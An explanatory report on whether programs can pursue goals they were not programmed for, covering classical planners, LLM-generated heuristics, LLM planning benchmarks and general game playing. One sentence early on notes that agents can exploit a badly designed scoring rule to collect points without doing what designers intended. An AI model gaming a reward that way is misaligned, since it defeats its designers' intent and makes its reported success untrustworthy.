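# Whether Programs Can Pursue Goals They Were Not Specifically Programmed For: General-Purpose Goal-Directed Behaviour in Simulated Environments

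## What does it mean to pursue a goal one was not programmed for?

General-purpose goal-directed behaviour is the ability of a computer program to work towards a goal that its authors never wrote code for. A chess computer does not have this ability, because its programmers built all of it for one goal, winning at chess. A household robot that could do whatever its owner asked would have a great deal of this ability.

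The ambition to build programs that can pursue goals they were not programmed for is about as old as artificial intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two definitions of the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as getting machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, a definition that a chess computer meets. The other definition goes back to John McCarthy and requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. McCarthy's definition is much harder to apply, because people always prepare a program for something.

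### Agents and simulated worlds

Most of the research takes place in simulated environments, which are worlds computed by software: a grid, a physics simulator, a video game. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the usual vocabulary. The agent is the program that acts. At each step t the environment is in some state sₜ, a full description of how things stand. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may show only part of the state, and chooses an action aₜ. The next state then follows from the rules of the world:

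sₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e)

The sign ∼ means "drawn from", since a world may contain chance, and e stands for the particular environment. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions:

aₜ ∼ π(· | hₜ, g)

Here hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and g is the task. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the task, and training pushes a learning agent to accumulate as much reward as it can. The most important feature for this report is that the environment e and the task g are separate variables, so the same task can be set in many worlds, and many tasks in one world. A policy built for a single task doesn't need g.

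*OpenApps* (2025), which introduces a simulator for agents that operate apps, lists some practical advantages of simulation: researchers can run a simulated world faster than real time, reset it to exactly the same starting point and read off its complete state. Interaction is also cheaper than in the real world, as *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes, and safer where mistakes would do damage. Games also make it clear who has won, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives as a reason for testing models on them. But designers can get the scoring rule wrong, so that an agent collects points without doing what they intended. Skill in a simulator also often transfers badly to anything outside it.

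### Four programs and a lamp

A simple example is a world of two rooms, each three squares by three, joined by a doorway one square wide with a locked door. A robot starts in the left room, where a key lies on the floor. A lamp on the far wall of the right room is switched off. The robot has seven actions: a step in each of four directions, "pick up", "drop" and "use". "Use" opens the door if the robot is beside it with the key, and flips the lamp if the robot is beside the lamp. The robot can be on any of 19 squares, the key can be in any of 20 places (those squares or the robot's hand), and the door and the lamp can each be in two conditions, so the world has at most 19 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 1,520 states.

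Some of the simulated worlds researchers use are very small. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, part of a family of grid worlds called MiniGrid, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. It scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so an agent that needs 20 of 100 allowed steps scores 0.82.

Now put four different programs in charge of the robot.

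The programmer of the fixed-goal program wrote both the goal and the plan into its code: walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door, use the key, walk to the lamp, and switch it on. A learning program trained only on the *Door Key* reward belongs in the same category. Its programmer did not write a plan, but the reward formula defines its only goal, and the program has no way to receive another after training.

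A menu program lets the user choose a goal from a list, such as "light the lamp", "fetch the key" or "open the door". A real case is the Farama Foundation's *Go To Door*, a MiniGrid task in which the instruction names a door in one of six colours. The user picks the goal when the program starts, so it is a run-time goal in a weak sense, but the programmer foresaw every option and wrote or trained a response to each.

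The goal-language program accepts any goal that its notation can express. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) builds on work by Allen Newell and uses a classic definition of a goal as a pair: the current state, and a set of final states that does not include it. The 1,520 states of the toy world form 2¹⁵²⁰ different sets, a number with 458 digits. Almost none of these sets describes anything a person would ask for, but there are too many for a programmer to write a routine for each. The programmer instead supplies the notation, a description of what each action does, and a search procedure that tries sequences of actions on that description until one ends in a final state. A goal such as "key on the floor under the lamp, door open, lamp on" then needs no new code. Whether every program with many goals must contain or learn a description of what its actions do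 is a question for theory.

Goal languages can also look like English. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) builds one for a grid world from phrases such as "go to", "pick up" and "put next to". The language has 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions, and an automatic checker decides whether the agent has carried one out. The instructions don't spell out every step, so an agent told to open a door may first have to find the key.

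But every notation leaves out some goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay point out that their own definition cannot express the goal of keeping the lamp lit, because the robot may already be in a final state and has to stay in one. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses a richer notation, derived from the one that planning programs use. It represents a goal as a small program that reads the record of what an agent did and returns a score. This notation can express "until" and "then", as well as goals that can be achieved more or less well. It still cannot express a goal about an object or relation for which it has no term.

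The goal-finding program gets no instruction. If an episode is won when the lamp is on and the key is back on its original square, the program has to discover that by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells that are given without their rules or winning conditions. A language model under test learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. So even here people have supplied a goal, but they haven't specified what counts as winning. They also supply a means of exploring and of forming and testing guesses, which they either wrote by hand or a model acquired in training.

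### General functions and task-specific code

All four programs need to get the robot from one square to another, and any of them could use a routine that computes the shortest path. This path-finder is a general facilitating function, meaning code or a learned ability that serves many different goals. Search, memory and prediction are other examples. Task-specific code is what people prepare for one task or one narrow family of tasks, and it includes prompts and tools as well as program text. A rough test is to change the goal and see which parts are still useful. If the new goal is to bring the key back to the left room, the path-finder is still useful but the line "once through the door, go to the lamp" is not.

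Many programs fall between being specifically programmed for a goal and not being programmed for it at all. For example, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wrote a bot by hand to produce demonstrations for learning agents. The bot breaks any instruction into six kinds of subgoal (open, close, pick up, drop, go next to, explore) and keeps them on a stack so that it can interrupt one to deal with another. It also remembers which squares it has seen and finds shortest paths. It can handle every level of their platform without a separate routine for each of the 10¹⁹ instructions, but they say they engineered it using knowledge of the tasks. If the bot had to light a lamp, a person would have to add a seventh kind of subgoal.

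Code that helps with many goals in one world may not help in others. A list of a game's crafting recipes helps with every crafting goal in that game but is useless elsewhere. A path-finder is more general because it works in any world with places and obstacles, but it would not help in a card game.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents a one-paragraph objective to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in Minecraft, a game of blocks in which players gather materials and craft tools. The agents acted by writing programs for Mineflayer, a public library with commands for digging, placing blocks and crafting, and they had its path-finding plugin. They received no route, strategy or ready-made skills, and they won. The plugin is general in that it serves any goal that involves walking, but Faldor and colleagues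 rightly list it as a limitation, because human players find their way by eye. They also list the model's prior knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer. Much of the agents' knowledge of the game came from training data rather than task-specific code, such as recipes entered by a programmer, but it still meant that they did not have to work everything out by playing.

### New to whom?

"Not specifically programmed" is therefore a matter of degree that depends on what has changed. Suppose a team developed a program using the task of lighting the lamp in the two rooms. If the team then asks it to leave the key under the lamp, only the goal is new. Lighting a lamp in a five-room house where levers open the doors keeps the goal but changes the world, and locking the cat in the cellar of that house changes both.

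Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others, and experimenters distinguish between them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents trained by reward, treats unseen tasks in a familiar environment as the most basic test. It uses "cross-domain generalization" for environments that played no part in training and may differ in their states, actions and dynamics. *SIMA 2* (2025), on an agent that plays 3D video games, makes a similar distinction. All its evaluations start from saved positions absent from the training data, but the menus, maps and items are mostly familiar. A harder set uses games that the agent never trained on. One of these, Minecraft, is only partly new to the agent because Gemini, the language model it is built on, already has a good deal of information about how Minecraft looks and what things in it are called.

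A task can be new to a program but not to its developers. Chollet separates two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not met, while developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met. If a team knows the lever house is coming and trains its program on a thousand other lever houses, the test house is still new to the program, so a good result counts as system-centric generalisation. It is a poor example of developer-aware generalisation because the team foresaw the problem and prepared for it.

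Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence because developers can make a program more skilled, without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or adding training data. If an engineer solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Given enough recorded play, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game, but that table would be useless at a different game.

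Chollet holds that a program which plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility does not generalise at all, because neither it nor its creator faced any uncertainty about the game. By the same reasoning, the goal-language program's planner, which searches all 1,520 states of the toy world, does not generalise, even though it reaches goals that nobody wrote code for. The phrase "a goal it was not programmed for" can therefore describe two different achievements. One is reaching a goal without code written for that particular goal, which the planner does easily. The other is coping with something the program's makers did not foresee, which the planner has not done.

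*ARC-AGI-3* tries to test systems on unforeseen tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 environments as a demonstration and kept 110 others private, which it deliberately made unlike the public ones. Its official ranking excludes systems specially prepared for particular public games or for games of this type in general. Keeping environments private only approximates Chollet's standard, because outsiders can rarely check what a large model was trained on. In tests on an earlier ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention this code.

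### Whose goal is it?

In most of these cases a person supplies the goal. It is not obvious what it would mean for a program to set its own goals, as one might expect a truly general agent to do. Covrigaru and Lindsay classify goals by whether they are built in or acquired later, and by whether they are formulated outside the system (exogenous) or created inside it (endogenous). If a user types "light the lamp", the goal is acquired and exogenous. If the program derives the goal "get the key" because a door is locked, that goal is acquired and endogenous.

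They argue that neither distinction has much to do with autonomy. The operating system UNIX acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, and a random generator could keep producing endogenous goals, yet few people would call either autonomous. In a deterministic system, a new goal can only come from outside or arise as a subgoal of an existing one. They conclude that a system is autonomous if it can choose which of several independent, top-level goals to pursue next. Someone deciding between television and the cinema decides autonomously, even though both options existed beforehand. A chess computer is not autonomous in this sense because it has no such goals to choose between.

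If people are deterministic systems too, as Covrigaru and Lindsay assume, this argument implies that people never have truly new goals either. Covrigaru and Lindsay also think that autonomy depends partly on the observer. Establishing whether a system really has the goal its behaviour suggests requires separate tests. There is some evidence, however, on how closely self-chosen goals follow what a system's makers put in.

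*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent, built on a small language model, that proposed its own tasks. Over repeated runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker, all common exercises in the text such models are trained on. It did not explore its surroundings unless the prompt encouraged it to. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six larger models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each three times. All six runs of the two OpenAI models turned into organised projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned into philosophising about its own nature. Three runs per model is a small sample, but such regularity is what one would expect if the "free" choice came largely from training, which is also Szeider's reading.

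People seem to come up with more varied goals. When Davidson and colleagues asked participants to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom, half of the distinct structures in the 98 games occurred only once. They then wrote a program that invents games by altering and recombining goal programs, guided by a measure of human-likeness learned from those 98 games. When the program's games were of types that participants had also produced, raters scored them much like the human games. They rated games of new types as less human-like and less fun to watch.

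The goal-finding program is hard to classify under this scheme. The ARC Prize Foundation counts "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and writes of the agent's "intrinsic drive". But the designers of each game set the winning condition in advance, and the agent has to discover it. In Covrigaru and Lindsay's terms, such a goal is exogenous.

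## How does a planner pursue any goal stated in its language?

The goal-language program in the two-room world is a planner because it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the user's goal. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon built a famous early planner, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957. In *Intentions and Goals*, Marvin Minsky credits it as the first machine that clearly showed aim, persistence and resourcefulness together.

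### The General Problem Solver

A person who wants GPS to solve a problem has to give it a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. As UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains, it also needs a way of identifying differences between states, and a "table of connections" that lists which operators might reduce which differences. GPS then works roughly like this:

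1. Compare the present state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most serious difference, according to a ranking that a person has supplied.
3. Look in the table for an operator that reduces this difference.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it. If they don't, make the missing preconditions a subgoal and start again at step 1 with that subgoal.
5. Compare the new state with the goal. If things have got worse, go back and try another operator.

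In the toy world, the seven squares along the middle row are numbered from left to right. The key is on square 1, the robot is on square 3, square 4 is the locked doorway, and the lamp is beside square 7. The only difference between the current state and the goal, "lamp on", is that the lamp is off, and the table connects this difference with using the lamp. The robot must be on square 7 to do that, so getting there becomes a subgoal. Walking there requires an open door, opening the door requires the key, and picking up the key requires the robot to be on square 1. The robot can walk to square 1 straight away, so GPS has found a first step, although nobody told it to fetch the key first.

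If the goal becomes "lamp on, and key on square 1", the lamp is still the only difference, because the key is already on square 1. But every solution involves picking up the key, which creates a second difference. Minsky considers this a severe limitation: a program that only reduces differences cannot take a step that moves it further from the goal now but allows progress later. UT Austin's *Problems with GPS* adds that achieving a subgoal can undo a higher-level goal and send the program round in a loop. The difference from the goal may also be a poor guide to action, as in chess, where knowing what checkmate looks like doesn't tell a player how to open the game.

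### How general was it?

In *GPS*, Ernst and Newell (1969) tested the program's generality on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, measuring water with two jugs, simple symbolic integration, proving theorems in logic, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. The same problem-solving core worked on all of them. For each one, however, a person had to supply a way of representing the objects, the operators, the differences, the ranking of the differences, and the connections between differences and operators.

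These ingredients could contain much of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. GPS goes more or less straight to the answer if the person has already ranked a misplaced large disc as more serious than a misplaced small one. With the opposite ranking, it would put the small discs in place first and then have to move them again.

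Ernst and Newell wanted GPS to accept a wider range of problems without becoming worse at solving them, but found that these aims conflict. A representation that suits eleven tasks gives the program less to exploit in any one of them, and GPS solved only fairly simple examples of each. James Slagle had already written a program in 1961 that did only symbolic integration, and it was far better at it than GPS. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) lists "power versus generality" among the issues that divided the field, and dates it to 1965–1975.

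In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised the program's name and complained about researchers who name programs after the abilities they hope to produce. He thought the words "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement about a rather stupid program for solving puzzles, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

McDermott was right about the range of problems GPS could solve, but its design was general in that Ernst and Newell could switch it from water-jug problems to logic by changing the problem description and leaving the solver alone. McDermott later led the design of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which relies on the same separation between problem and solver. PDDL was first used in a 1998 competition, and most planners now read problems written in it.

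### Procedures for goals or descriptions of actions

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, instead had a procedure for each kind of goal. It simulated a table with coloured blocks and pyramids, which a user could have it rearrange by typing requests in English. The procedure for putting one block on another found a space, grasped the block, moved it and let go. The procedure for grasping a block first called another to clear off anything on top of it. Because the procedures could call each other, SHRDLU could carry out many commands that Winograd had not programmed individually. But for a new kind of goal, such as painting a block, a programmer would have had to write a new procedure.

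STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, needs only a description of each action. The description has three parts: preconditions that must hold before the action, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. Everything on neither list stays as it was. Six descriptions are enough for the toy world:

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
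|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from x to neighbouring square y | robot on x; door open if y is 4 | robot on y | robot on x |
| Pick up key on x | robot on x; key on x | holding key | key on x |
| Drop key on x | robot on x; holding key | key on x | holding key |
| Open door | robot on 3; holding key; door locked | door open | door locked |
| Light lamp | robot on 7; lamp off | lamp on | lamp off |
| Put out lamp | robot on 7; lamp on | lamp off | lamp on |

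Like GPS, STRIPS works backwards from what is missing, but it doesn't need a person to supply a table of connections. If "lamp on" is missing, the planner looks for an action with "lamp on" in its add list, and that action's preconditions become the next subgoals.

The finished plan has eleven actions. The robot walks to squares 2 and 1 and picks up the key, which replaces "key on 1" with "holding key" in the state. It walks back to squares 2 and 3 and opens the door, which replaces "door locked" with "door open". It then walks to squares 4, 5, 6 and 7 and lights the lamp.

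The same six descriptions work for other goals too. If a goal is a list of facts that should be true, it can specify one of 19 squares for the robot, one of 20 places for the key, and one of two conditions each for the door and the lamp, and it can leave out any of these. That makes 20 × 21 × 3 × 3 = 3,780 combinations, or 3,779 without the empty one. This is far fewer than the 2¹⁵²⁰ sets of states, most of which need a richer notation with words like "or", but it covers nearly everything a person would ask of the robot.

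### Estimating the distance to a goal

A planner may take too long to find a way to reach a goal, even when the goal can be stated in its language. *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Tudor, 2025) used a logic-based planner in VirtualHome, a simulator of apartments. The user gives each task as a final state, such as the agent holding the remote control. Even in a test world with six objects, the plan for grabbing the remote could involve walking to every other object first. An apartment has nearly 500 objects, and some searches there ran for more than twelve hours without finishing.

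Tudor could fix this with a task-specific rule that suggests walking to an object before grabbing it, but would then need a similar rule for every other kind of goal that requires being close to something. A more general solution was to remove all facts and rules that the goal does not depend on. This cut the time for grabbing the remote from 13,925 seconds to 0.55.

Most modern planners rely on a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. One way to compute a heuristic for any domain is to ignore the delete lists. In this relaxed version of the toy world, a robot that walks from square 3 to square 2 is then on both squares at once. Facts only accumulate, so the planner can go round by round, adding every fact that some action could now make true:

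- "robot on 2" appears in round 1, "robot on 1" in round 2 and "holding key" in round 3.
- "Door open" appears in round 4, because the robot still counts as being on square 3.
- The robot reaches squares 4 to 7 in rounds 5 to 8, and "lamp on" appears in round 9.

The planner then works backwards from "lamp on" and counts the actions needed, which gives an estimate of 9. The real plan takes 11 actions, because the estimate leaves out the two needed to walk back from the key to the door. FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, made this kind of estimate popular. Nothing in the calculation is specific to keys or lamps, so it is a general facilitating function.

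But the estimate can be badly wrong. For the goal "lamp on, and key on square 1" it is still 9, because the relaxed world never deletes "key on 1". The shortest real plan has 16 actions, because the robot has to open the door, take the key back and then go to the lamp.

Even for the simpler goal, the estimate doesn't fall as the robot approaches the key. It stays at 9 on squares 3, 2 and 1, because each step towards the key adds a step to the walk back, and it falls to 8 only when the robot picks up the key. Hill climbing, a method that only ever moves to a state with a lower estimate, would be stuck at the start. Greedy best-first search gets across such a plateau because it keeps a list of all the states it has generated and always continues from the one with the lowest estimate, but it may have to look at a huge number of states.

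No heuristic is likely to remove this problem altogether. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for descriptions made up of individual facts, like those of the toy world. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Plans can also be extremely long. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A planner can check whether such a plan exists without storing it, by trying possible halfway states and checking each half in the same way, but this may take extremely long.

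PDDL lets people write actions with variables, like the x and y in the table above, so a short description can stand for a vast number of facts. Planning from such descriptions is even harder (EXPSPACE-hard), as Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp note in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026). These results describe the worst case, and many large problems are easy in practice. But they mean a planner that accepts every goal in its language will not reach all of them in any reasonable time.

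### Language models that write heuristics

PDDL separates the domain, which defines the actions and the types of fact, from the task, which specifies particular objects, a starting state and a goal. A heuristic written for one domain can be much more accurate than a general one, but traditionally an expert had to write it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used language models to write such heuristics.

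For each domain, the researchers asked a model for 25 heuristics in Python, ran all of them on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most tasks. They then tested it on much larger tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488. The heuristic guided an ordinary search procedure, so a bad one could waste time but not produce an invalid plan.

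Across eight domains, heuristics generated by the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks in a slow Python planner, where FF's heuristic solved 243. The best of six traditional heuristics solved 324 in a much faster C++ planner, and a method that learns a heuristic for each domain solved 371. DeepSeek R1's 25 attempts cost about 77 cents per domain. Its heuristic did worse than FF's in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles in a pattern, solving 4 of 90 tasks to FF's 10.

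These heuristics are task-specific code that no person wrote, and some are very narrow. In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate. DeepSeek R1's program looks for a man called Bob, because that was his name in the examples, and rates any state without a Bob as infinitely far from the goal. It also adds up the work of tightening every loose nut without checking what the goal is. If a user wanted Bob to carry two spanners to the gate and leave the nuts alone, the estimates would be of little use. The method works for many domains, but it can produce a program that works only for the goals its examples suggested.

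Pereira and colleagues improved the method by telling the language model where its heuristic fails. They wanted "direct" heuristics, with which hill climbing never gets stuck. From every state that hill climbing can reach by always lowering the estimate, some action must lower it again. FF's estimate for the toy world violates this on the first square. When a program finds a violation in a training task, it gives the language model the state, along with the estimates for that state and all its neighbours, and prompts it for a better heuristic.

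In one Blocksworld example, two blocks have to swap places. The model's first heuristic estimated 4 for the starting state but 5 after either block was lifted, because it counted the conflict between the blocks only when the arm held one of them. The final version counts the conflict from the start, so its estimate falls from 6 to 5 after the first move and the arm can proceed.

Pereira and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested its heuristics on 900 tasks from ten domains. Hill climbing with the direct heuristics solved 623 tasks on average. With greedy best-first search, the earlier method of picking the best of 25 heuristics solved 573 using the same model, and FF's heuristic solved 298. FF's heuristic solved only 30 with hill climbing. The new method needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25. The heuristics also remained direct on tasks much larger than those in training.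 Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, and the other failures were due to the five-minute time limit.

When the researchers told the model only which task its heuristic had failed to solve, not where it had gone wrong, hill climbing solved 412 tasks. Much of the improvement therefore came from the counterexamples, which require an exact description of the actions.

### Language models that plan by themselves

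A language model can also try to write the plan without a search program. Early models were very bad at this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. They generated the tasks for the study so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each prompt contained the domain, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task.

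The researchers then replaced all names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, for which "door" is just a symbol, but it removes the hints that a language model can get from what the names mean. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu, DecStar and LAMA are conventional planners, and the first two won tracks of the 2023 planning competition.

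| System | Normal names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than the Gemini 4 agents that beat Minecraft, thus did better than the best planner when names were normal and about as well when they were scrambled. But the two were strong in different domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

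The model's written reasoning shows that it often recognised familiar puzzles under their disguise, but this cannot explain most of its success. It identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone, and also identified Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport. It never identified the other four domains. Yet its score fell by 7 tasks in total on the four domains it recognised and by the same number on the four it did not.

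It did use some domain-specific strategies. In Blocksworld it often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which works for any arrangement but can take more moves than necessary. It also needed far more computing power than the conventional planners, which typically solved tasks within seconds on a single processor core. Unlike them, it does not guarantee that its plans are valid, so a user still needs an exact description of the actions, or an environment to try them in, to check whether a plan works.

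## Can one program play games whose rules it has never seen?

In a game like chess, the opponent also moves, so a fixed plan is not enough. General game playing is the attempt to build a program that can play any such game from a description of its rules. Stanford University's logic group ran an annual competition for these programs from 2005 to 2016. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit it with renewing interest in general methods after decades of highly specialised programs for single games.

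### What a player receives

The organisers write each game in the Game Description Language (GDL), a notation based on logic. It resembles PDDL, the language that planners read, but it also covers several players and their scores. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, use tic-tac-toe as their example. In words, part of its description comes to this:

- At the start every cell is blank, and it is the x-player's turn.
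- A player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn.
- If the x-player marks a blank cell, that cell contains an x in the next state.
- The x-player scores 100 if there is a line of x's and 0 if there is a line of o's.
- The game is over if there is a line of x's.

Chess takes several hundred lines. The organisers also like odd variants, such as checkers on a cylindrical board.

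When a match begins, a server sends each program the rules, its role (x or o, for example) and two time limits. The start clock limits preparation before the first move to perhaps 90 seconds, and the play clock limits each move to perhaps 30. If a program sends an illegal move, the server replaces it with a random legal one. The rules include the winning condition, so in every match the program receives a run-time goal as well as a new world.

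In competitions, the organisers scramble every word except GDL's own keywords, such as "legal" and "terminal". This stops a programmer from including a chess program that runs when it finds the word "bishop". A program could still recognise a familiar game from the structure of its rules, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban.

### Judging a position in an unknown game

Chess programs traditionally look some moves ahead and then apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is from features like the number of pieces left. Nobody can write such a function in advance for an unknown game, so the early winners relied on features that matter in many games, such as mobility (the number of legal moves a player has). Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, played practice games during the start clock to decide how much weight to give each feature.

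This could go badly wrong, as it did in the 2006 final described by Genesereth and Björnsson. The game was a version of checkers with forced moves, and Cluneplayer put a lot of weight on restricting its opponent's moves. The best way it could find to do so was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to recapture.

CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson built at Reykjavik University, won in 2007 without any evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing a large number of simulated games. Each simulation has four steps:

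1. Select: start from the current position and follow the tree of positions stored so far, choosing each move by the formula below.
2. Expand: on reaching a position that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Play out: continue with random moves for all players until the game ends.
4. Back up: use the final score to update the average of every move on the path through the tree.

The selection formula is:

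a* = argmax [ Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ) ]

Here N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through position s, N(s, a) is how many of them chose move a, and Q(s, a) is the average score that followed. "Argmax" means the program picks the move with the highest total. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. C controls the size of this bonus, and CadiaPlayer used a value of 40. The program tries any untried move first.

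Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Times tried | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 11.1 | 66.1 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 27.1 | 67.1 |

The program tries C next, despite its low average, because ten simulations are not much evidence. If the simulated game ends in a loss, C's average falls to 36.4 and its total to 62.3, so the program goes back to A. If it ends in a win, C's total rises to about 71 and the program tries it again. When time runs out, CadiaPlayer makes the move with the highest average.

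This procedure requires the program to list the legal moves, work out the next position, detect the end of the game and read off the score. The GDL description is enough for all of that, so the procedure itself doesn't refer to pieces, lines or boards. Random play can help identify good moves because both sides play equally badly in the simulations, so the side with the better position still tends to win more often.

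The selection formula makes CadiaPlayer much stronger. Björnsson and Finnsson tested it against a version that chose all its simulated moves at random, in 250-game matches at eight games. CadiaPlayer won between 77% and 93% of the points. When two identical players competed and one had twice as much time, that player won between 63% and 78% of the points.

### The competition record

In the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer played over 40 types of game. In the harder second half, it scored more than 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all scored well under 70%. It won the competition again in 2008 and 2012, and by then almost every entrant used some version of tree search. Eric Piette's doctoral research produced the last winner, according to CRIL's *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016).

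The organisers also began matching the winning program against a person. The person won the first match, and the program won every later one through 2012. These were exhibition matches, so they are weak evidence about how the programs compare with strong human players.

Tree search has trouble judging a move when the opponent has only one good reply. In Breakthrough, where the first player to get a piece to the far side of the board wins, CadiaPlayer at first tended to push an advanced piece onto a square where the opponent could capture it. Any reply except the capture would have lost the game for the opponent, so the blunder scored well in most random playouts. Björnsson and Finnsson had the program record each move's average result across all positions and favour the successful moves in its playouts. The improved version won 89% of its Breakthrough games against the old one, but the change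 made no difference in Connect Four. The improvement is a general facilitating function because the program collects the averages itself while it plays.

Some chess-like games are also difficult because two random players can go on for a very long time without making progress, so each simulation takes too long. Finnsson and Björnsson later combined several ways of guiding the simulations, which helped with chess-like games too.

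Complex single-player puzzles were even worse, because a random playout is very unlikely to find the solution. For the 2008 competition, Björnsson and Finnsson tried adding a planner's heuristic, computed from a relaxed version of the puzzle, but dropped it because it was too slow and unreliable.

The programs also did not make good use of a game's structure. If a game consists of two independent games played side by side, with ten moves available in each, a program that doesn't detect this has to consider 100 combinations at every turn. Researchers had published algorithms for finding such divisions, but Genesereth and Björnsson reported in 2013 that no entrant had used them effectively. The original GDL could not express hidden cards or dice, which needed an extended language.

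In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), programs play simple two-dimensional arcade games without being shown the rules. The organisers write the rules in a description language. *General Video Game AI* (2018) traces this language to a proposal that Tom Schaul turned into a working system in 2013, a year before the first competition. Programs have only milliseconds to choose each move. In the planning track, they can still try out actions in a simulator, so tree search works without a written description. The learning track removes the simulator too, so programs have to learn from what happens in the game.

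### Training again for each game

The most famous game-playing systems of the past decade are general in a different way. In 2015, DeepMind described a system in *Nature* that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It used the same learning algorithm, network design and settings for every game, and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

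DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) combined tree search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win, so the search does not need random playouts. AlphaZero beat the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go after training on thousands of specialised processors for nine hours, twelve hours and thirteen days respectively. Each game had its own network. The chess network cannot play Go, because its inputs describe an 8-by-8 board and its outputs are chess moves.

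Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, handles a much wider range of tasks. It learns a world model from its own experience and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. Learning algorithms often need an expert to adjust them for each new task, but Dreamer worked with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Atari games.

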